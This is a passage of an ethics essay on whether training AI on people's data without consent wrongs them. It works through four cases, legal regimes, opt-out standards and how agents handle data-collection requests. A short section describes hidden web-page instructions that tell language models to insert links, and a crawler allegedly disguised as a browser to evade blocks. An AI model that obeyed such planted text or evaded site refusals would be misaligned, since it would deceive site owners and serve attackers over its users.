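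She neither consented nor refused, because she never heard the question. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out that year, while Google and Meta showed users no clear way to do so. A company also cannot easily say that it needs everyone's chats, because Anthropic was building leading models before it began training on them by default.

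So the company has wronged her. It should tell her directly what happened, ask her plainly about future use of her conversations, apologize, and remove her conversations from its corpus. The researchers paid their volunteers $5 for their conversations, about a cent per conversation, which gives a rough idea of what the company saved. But those volunteers were willing to sell, and paying her now wouldn't give her back the choice.

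Even her consent wouldn't have covered her mother, who has her own claim over information about her health. The company can't easily ask the mother, but it could filter out conversations about other people's illnesses.

### The verdicts compared

The upper part of the table asks whether each person was wronged according to each account of harmless wrongs.

| | Novelist | Patient | Illustrator | Chatbot user |
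|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed? | No | No | No | No |
| **Wronged, according to:** | | | | |
| Authority over what is yours | No | No | Yes | If her messages are hers to control |
| Conventions and practices | No | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Legitimate expectations | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Control as an interest (so also harmed) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules that prevent harm | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
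| Bowen's safety | No | Perhaps | No | If a leak could easily have happened |
| Wrongs require harm | No | No | No | No |
| **Claims:** | | | | |
| Privacy | None | Contextual integrity only | None | Control and contextual integrity |
| Research ethics | None | None, as the posts are public | None, as the pictures are public | Strong |
| Author's claim | Labour theory only | Labour theory only | Labour theory, and a strong claim as site owner | Labour theory only |
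| Share of the earnings | Not established | Not established | The licence fee saved | Perhaps a few dollars |
| **Consent** | Not asked | Not asked | Refused | Not clearly asked |
| **Justified?** | Nothing to justify | Probably not | No | No |
| **Verdict** | Not wronged | Probably wronged, slightly | Wronged | Wronged |
| **Owed** | Nothing | Public notice, removal on request | Deletion, apology, $24–48 | Direct notice, apology, a real choice, deletion |

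Someone who agrees with Doyle that harmless voyeurism isn't wrong could answer "no" in all four cases. The other accounts agree most about the illustrator and the novelist. The verdict on the patient is the least certain because it depends on how much weight we give the forum's purpose and a leak that didn't happen.

### One fact changed

Suppose the novel's copyright page says nobody may use the book to train AI. In *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl found such statements in 29 of 187 recent bestsellers on Amazon's Canadian site and in 13 of 77 "hot new releases". They think the statements probably have no legal force in the US or Canada.

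The verdict stays the same, because a refusal alone doesn't create a claim. The illustrator's notice is different because it sets terms for using her own website. It would still be considerate to leave the novel out, and the developer would lose little by doing so, since it has 299,999 other books. The verdict might change in the European Union, where a 2019 directive lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining. A law like that can establish the kind of practice that Owens and Taylor think some wrongs depend on.

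Suppose the developer in the patient's case had removed names and other identifying details before training. The model could then hardly have disclosed her illness, even if other websites had copied the posts, and the company wouldn't have received information about an identifiable person. The company probably wouldn't have wronged her.

The illustrator's case changes most if she has no website and posts her pictures on a large platform that admits AI crawlers, writing under each picture that she refuses training. The developer now uses the platform's computers with the platform's permission, so her strongest claim disappears and the developer probably doesn't wrong her. She may have a complaint against the platform if it hid the permission in its terms. Bozenhard found this weakness in McIntyre's argument.

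Finally, suppose the chatbot user had found the setting and switched it off, and the company trained on her messages anyway. It would have wronged her more seriously, because it would have ignored her refusal and broken its word. An explanation would not be enough, though it might be for a badly designed menu.

### Where a judge is likely to go wrong

Legal permission is not the same as consent. Judge Alsup's ruling suggests that the novelist's developer broke no copyright law, but she didn't agree to anything. She has no complaint because she has no claim against this use of her work, so her consent wasn't needed. Confusing permission with consent matters more for the patient, who does seem to have a claim. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, consent is only one of several grounds on which a company can process personal data. Another is the company's own "legitimate interests".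 *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the GDPR doesn't yet give people an explicit right to opt out of AI training, though they can object to processing based on legitimate interests. So even if the developer complied with the GDPR, the patient may not have agreed.

A law that requires consent may still accept a poor version of it. Pistilli and Trevelin use the term "manufactured consent" for cases where a company meets the legal requirements but people have no meaningful choice. A lawyer could approve the chatbot user's default setting even though it is no evidence of what she wanted.

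A judge could also easily count a lost licence fee twice, by finding that the developer harmed the novelist by not paying her the $5,000 that HarperCollins got per book, and then awarding her another $5,000 as her share of the earnings. A single licence would have covered both. Even counting the fee once is a mistake if it is the only evidence of a wrong. Judge Alsup and Judge Chhabria both rejected that use of a lost fee as circular, according to Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025). The argument is no stronger if the author would have sold a licence. In *Kadrey*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) recorded that all thirteen authors were open to licensing their books for training, but that no company had ever asked them.

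Thomson Reuters took the other side in its case against Ross, arguing that Ross had harmed an emerging market for AI training data as well as the market for Westlaw subscriptions, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. A judge who accepts this should still count the fee only once. In the illustrator's case, the fee is safe to use because her control over her website already shows that the developer wronged her.

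The fact that someone's data made no difference to a model doesn't show that they weren't wronged. The illustrator supplied one image in 1.7 million. The chatbot user supplied one token in 22 million, assuming 1,500 tokens a conversation. The novelist supplied one in 115 million and the patient one in 417 million. If the size of the contribution determined the strength of the complaint, the patient's would be the weakest, but hers is stronger than the novelist's. One Prindle Institute article calls the effect of a single image on a model "infinitesimal" but warns that this doesn't make the practice ethical.

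In a more violent example from Bowen, a hitman shoots his victim while an admirer waits nearby, ready to fire if the hitman fails. The victim would have died at the same moment anyway, so the hitman made him no worse off but obviously wronged him.

Harmless uses of data can wrong people, but it doesn't follow that every use without consent does. The hitman's victim had a right not to be shot. The developer in the novelist's case violated no comparable right, and the novelist would have to show that she had one before her lack of consent could count against the developer.

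## What developers and AI systems should do about consent

In all four cases, the question of whether the developer had wronged anyone came up after training. A developer can ask this while it is still building the corpus, when leaving out a document takes almost no effort. What it should do depends partly on whether people can be wronged without being harmed. A sceptic, who thinks only harm can wrong people, would skip some of the steps and take others for different reasons.

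### Sorting the data and recording where it came from

The developer first has to identify the data in which somebody plausibly has a claim. Software can do this roughly. Olmo 3's developers sorted billions of web pages by topic and removed PDFs with certain personal details, so a developer could train a similar classifier to find posts from patients' forums or pictures of identifiable people.

Private messages, patients' notes and intimate pictures need the most care, as does anything that identifies a person and comes from a place with its own terms, such as a support group. Material from sites that refuse AI crawlers needs separate treatment because the claim there belongs to the site owner. Everything else, including the man's advice about the tap, forms a third group, which is probably most of the web. The classifier will make mistakes, and on Dougherty's view of consent the developer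 should err towards caution with health information but needn't do so with plumbing advice.

A sceptic would also sort the data, but by what a model might disclose and who might be harmed. A home address needs care on either view, but the sceptic would require none for a message stripped of every identifying detail, even if its writer had refused consent.

For each source, the developer should record the date of collection, the licence or terms, and any notice in place at the time. Otherwise the developer can't tell later whether somebody had refused. The record should also name the model behind any synthetic text. As Hutiri and colleagues point out, models increasingly learn from the output of earlier models, and nobody can then trace the people whose work made that output possible. Even a sceptic would want most of these records, because a developer that discovers a leak has to find where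 it came from.

### Honouring refusals, including late ones

A developer should obey any refusal it finds when it collects data, whether in robots.txt, in a sentence on the page or in a user's settings. Refusals that come after the data is collected are harder to deal with. Suppose a crawler copies an illustrator's pictures in February, while her site admits all crawlers. She bars AI crawlers in March, and training starts in June. McIntyre's gallery example doesn't help her, because she is like a gallery that banned cameras after the visitor took the photograph. She had a claim to control access to her website, and nobody infringed it.

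A chatbot user who changes her setting in March is in a stronger position. Her claim is over what the company does with her messages, and in June the company hasn't yet trained on them. She can still withdraw permission, as a host can withdraw an invitation before the guest arrives. So a late refusal binds the developer when the claim concerns what the developer does with the data, but may not when it concerns only how the developer got the data.

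In practice it is simpler to honour refusals made both before and after the data was collected. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models that Swiss universities released in 2025, applied sites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages from much older crawls. Unlearning data from a trained model is unreliable, so when a refusal arrives after training, the developer can promise to leave the data out of the next model.

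The sceptic would drop this step for harmless uses, except where a general rule of obeying refusals prevents harm, as it probably does for private messages.

### What it costs to use only permitted data

If performance grows as a power of the amount of data, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe, then with an exponent of 0.4, removing 5% of a corpus makes the model about 2% worse. The actual loss may be smaller, because developers often have more text than they can afford to train on and can replace what they remove.

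In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without the pages whose owners had opted out, keeping the rest of the recipe the same. Leaving those pages out caused almost no loss in general knowledge, but models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when they lacked the major publishers' content. That fits the audit by Longpre and others, which found that the best-maintained sources had restricted access most often.

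Full-sized models give a less controlled comparison. Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text. On a set of general language tests, the larger version averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these tests were multilingual, which suits Apertus because about 40% of its training text is not in English. The Common Pile models that matched Llama 1 and Llama 2 were trained on one and two trillion tokens. They did relatively well on exam-style questions and less well on a test of everyday common sense, perhaps because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs and hobby sites.

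The Common Pile's developers relied on permission, while Apertus's developers removed text whose owners had objected and so still treated silence as consent. The developers of CommonCanvas (2023) also relied on permission. They trained image generators on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, and people rated the largest generator about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on far more images.

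All these models are far behind the best models of late 2026. But the best models also had much larger budgets, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance a developer loses by using only permitted data. Fan's experiment measures that loss better, though only for small models. It suggests that a developer can honour refusals with little loss in most fields and may have to pay publishers in a few.

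### Asking, giving notice, and offering payment or removal

Chatbot companies and hospitals can ask people for consent to train on their data, and on most accounts of harmless wrongs they should. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, object that consent to training is a single yes or no to every future use of a model. They propose asking again when somebody uses the model. For example, a singer might let people imitate her voice for a birthday song but not for an advertisement, and an AI agent would check each request against her conditions before producing anything.

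This would help the singer, whose complaint is about outputs, as the voice actor's was. It would do little for the chatbot user, because no request to the model would mention her. A song can also have several singers, a writer and a producer, each with different conditions. And artists may want to bar imitations of their style, which they have no clear right to control. (Sony also owns a large music catalogue, so it stands to gain from such a system.)

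Where asking for consent is impracticable, developers should give notice instead. Authors generally can't find out whether a developer used a particular work, but most could check if developers published a list of the books and websites they used. Publishing the whole corpus would tell authors more, but it would expose the people described in the documents, so it is better to publish only the list and answer questions about personal data privately. Contextual integrity supports giving notice, because people can't object to a new flow of information that they don't know about. The sceptic would require notice only where people can use it to avoid harm, and might add that notice itself harms people by upsetting them.

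Along with the notice, the developer should offer to remove people's data and, for claims as strong as the illustrator's, perhaps offer payment. Developers can pay authors collectively. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) reports that British licensing bodies are developing a scheme under which developers would pay authors through a common organisation. The sceptic would pay only for losses and remove only what a model might disclose.

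### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to making a refusal binding whether or not anyone is harmed. Its 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns. Article 4 allows mining for any purpose by anyone with lawful access, unless the rights holder has reserved the right. For online works, rights holders can do this in a machine-readable form.

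Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine works for science, and rights holders can't opt out. But under the US Common Rule, a patient's refusal of broad consent protects her identifiable records, however valuable the study is. The difference makes sense if a data subject's claim is stronger than an author's.

It isn't settled whether a refusal written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, for copying a picture from an agency's website whose terms forbade automated use. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that an ordinary sentence might be enough, since software can now understand it. The appeal court, which rejected the claim in December 2025, was stricter because nobody had shown that software could do this in 2021, when the copying happened. That rule is reasonable for copying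 done in 2021, but it is a poor one for companies that sell language models today, since those models can understand such a sentence.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, the summary lists only the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text taken from each, so the woman who blogs about her illness would probably not find her site there. Kochetkov points out that rights holders have no other routine way to check whether a developer respected their wishes.

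A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt, respect paywalls, keep their crawlers off known piracy sites and give rights holders a way to complain. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta declined.

European data protection law separately covers the people the data is about. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that a developer may be able to rely on legitimate interests rather than consent, if it needs the data and people's interests don't outweigh its own. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. The European Commission has since proposed writing the legitimate-interests ground for AI into the law, with an unconditional right to object. That right would amount to an opt-out, which only helps people who know about it.

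The British government dropped the opt-out as its preferred policy in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, after most respondents to its consultation had rejected it. The government didn't choose a replacement.

US courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training doesn't automatically qualify and that judges must weigh all four fair use factors each time. The White House said in March 2026 that it thought such training was lawful but would leave the question to the courts. A California law in force since January 2026 makes developers publish a general description of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works.

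Kochetkov coded 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found no general duty to credit authors whose works developers train on. European and American documents mostly protect authors through procedures, without entitling them to anything specific. His counts depend on how he read each passage, but it is easy to verify that the duty is missing. If Bozenhard is right that creative life depends on acknowledgement, this omission is serious, and developers could credit authors without waiting for a law.

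### Standards for saying no

Developers can honour a refusal more easily if it has a standard form. Hutiri and colleagues compared ten ways of stating preferences in April 2026, including these:

| Proposal | Where the owner states the preference | Applies to | AI uses it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | a file on the site | whole site | none specifically |
| Content Signals | an extension of robots.txt | whole site | training, output |
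| AI Preferences | an extension of robots.txt | site, page or single item | training, output, search |
| ai.txt | a file on the site | site or single item | training, output, search, and finer actions such as translating |
| TDMRep | a file on the site, the page or the item's own file | site, page or single item | terms the owner chooses |

AI Preferences probably has the best chance of becoming common because it comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It was still a draft in April.

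It matters that people can attach a preference to an individual file, because a preference stored in a picture's file would travel with the picture onto Instagram, as long as the platform doesn't strip it out. It also matters that owners can allow search while refusing training. A novelist with a website may want readers to find her without having her work used for training, but robots.txt by itself only lets her admit or exclude particular crawlers.

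None of these standards forces anyone to comply. They mainly remove an excuse, because a developer that ignores a machine-readable "no" to training can't claim it thought the owner was worried about traffic.

### When a user tells an agent to collect people's data

With an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, anyone can now build a training corpus. For example, a user could tell an agent to copy every post from the Crohn's disease forum and fine-tune a support chatbot on them.

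OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains two rules that bear on such requests and that neither users nor businesses building on the models can override. Models must respect creators' rights, for instance by not printing a song's full lyrics or bypassing a paywall. They must also refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. In one example, a user asks for the email addresses, home addresses and card details of everyone at a company. The unacceptable answer is a plan to collect names from LinkedIn, guess the email addresses and see which ones bounce.

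A file of named patients and their symptoms seems to fall under the privacy rule, so the agent should at least remove the names. Beyond that, the rules give less guidance. The members' claim that their posts were for fellow patients can be disputed, and philosophers who have thought hard about harmless wrongs disagree about similar cases.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the revision's five values, care, includes attention to the people affected and to social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But the model should leave decisions to people. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but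 it must not treat its guess about what they will think later as their decision.

This deference is easiest to justify when the decision is the user's to make. A user who wants to send a rash email mainly risks their own interests, but no user can waive a claim that belongs to the members of a forum. So the agent can't treat the user's instruction as the members' consent. The user can still take responsibility for a judgement on which reasonable people differ, as an employer does.

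A conscientious research assistant would behave in much the same way. They would simply collect advice about taps if asked. If asked to copy the forum, they would mention its terms, suggest removing names and writing to its operator, and then probably do the work if it was lawful and the user still wanted it. They would refuse to get into members' private accounts or to train a model on thirty pictures of a former girlfriend. A sceptic's assistant would also refuse these last two requests, since both could easily do harm, but wouldn't mention the forum's terms once the names were removed.

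One change in the revision weakens protection for people other than the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and reports that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. Side effects often fall on others, such as a site owner whose server slows down. He regrets the change, though he mentions an AI model's opinion that it makes little difference in practice. Other changes strengthen protection. The highest-level rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private information, and models may not get round a restriction by delegating, so an agent that a site has turned away shouldn't send another agent disguised as an ordinary browser.

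Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should think and act, relying more on judgement than on rules. Under it, Claude should weigh privacy among other considerations, and should not harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf. That wording doesn't obviously cover harmless uses of people's data, but if Claude posed as a human visitor to get around a site's refusal, it would deceive the site's owner. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution's ideals, and Newsroom America reports a similar admission from OpenAI about its own models.

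### Notices that a human reader may ignore

AI agents constantly encounter instructions in the text they read. Some are malicious, such as instructions on a web page for language models to insert a link into their answers. OpenAI therefore gives web pages no authority by default and requires its models to treat any instructions there as information. Anthropic's constitution takes the same approach.

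An agent that finds a notice such as "No AI training on these pictures" should treat it as evidence of a refusal and take that into account in deciding how to carry out the user's request. The person who posted the notice has no authority to give the agent orders, just as someone who puts a "Private" sign on an office door doesn't become your employer, but you can still tell from the sign that they don't want you to go in.

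Harder cases arise when a notice bars machines from pages anyone may read. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of evading such blocks by disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity answered that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling. Google's tools for fetching pages at a user's request also generally ignore robots.txt, according to its documentation. Amazon sued Perplexity that November because Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon for customers without identifying itself. Perplexity argued that customers were entitled to choose their own assistant. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed.

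Perplexity's argument is plausible for a single page. Someone who asks an agent to summarise an article is reading it with help, as a blind person does with a screen reader, and the owner has opened the page to the public. The argument is much less plausible when a user asks for 40,000 pages to train on. A person would need about 667 hours to read them at a page a minute, and no owner who admits readers has agreed to copying on that scale. So an agent should generally follow a site's notice to machines when it does what only a machine could do, such as copying the whole site, and has more freedom when it acts for one reader.

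An AI agent that identifies itself honestly lets a site's owner decide whether to admit it. The drawback, as Noble warned, is that sites will shut out agents for bad reasons, such as to stop customers comparing prices. An agent that is shut out can tell the user, who can open the page in person. An owner's authority over access doesn't extend to what people may say afterwards, so a notice that forbids AI systems to mention a restaurant's bad reviews deserves no weight.

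AI companies expect others to respect their notices. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to crawl or scrape its services except as the terms allow. A company that sets such terms has little reason to object when the illustrator sets similar terms for her work.

### Questions about the model's own training data

The illustrator may also ask a chatbot whether it learned from her pictures. A language model has no list of its training documents. It may have learned some of what its developer has published about them, but its answer about a particular work is poor evidence. It may be able to describe a novel's plot because it trained on reviews, and it may be unable to quote a novel that was in its corpus, since most models don't memorise most books.

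A good answer would tell her what the developer has disclosed about its sources, that the model can't check for a particular work, and where she can look, ask or object. Both companies' published standards support this. The October revision says a model should be truthful about what it knows and is uncertain about, and Anthropic says it holds Claude to high standards of honesty. A model that assures her that its developer licensed everything, or apologises for having trained on her work, is guessing, and she may act on the guess.

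Developers can give people evidence of what is in the training data, which is better than the model's opinion. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, has a tool called OLMoTrace that finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. It works only because the institute publishes its corpora. A company with a private corpus could let people search for their own work and show them only whether it is there.

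Chatbots that search the web can also credit the pages they use, but often don't. Kochetkov cites research by Hardinges and Bejan (2026) in which more than 30% of answers from leading models with search gave no source. Hardinges and Bejan also warn that creators can get credit and still lose the visitors who paid for their work. Naming sources still lets readers find them, and chatbots can do it without any new law or standard.
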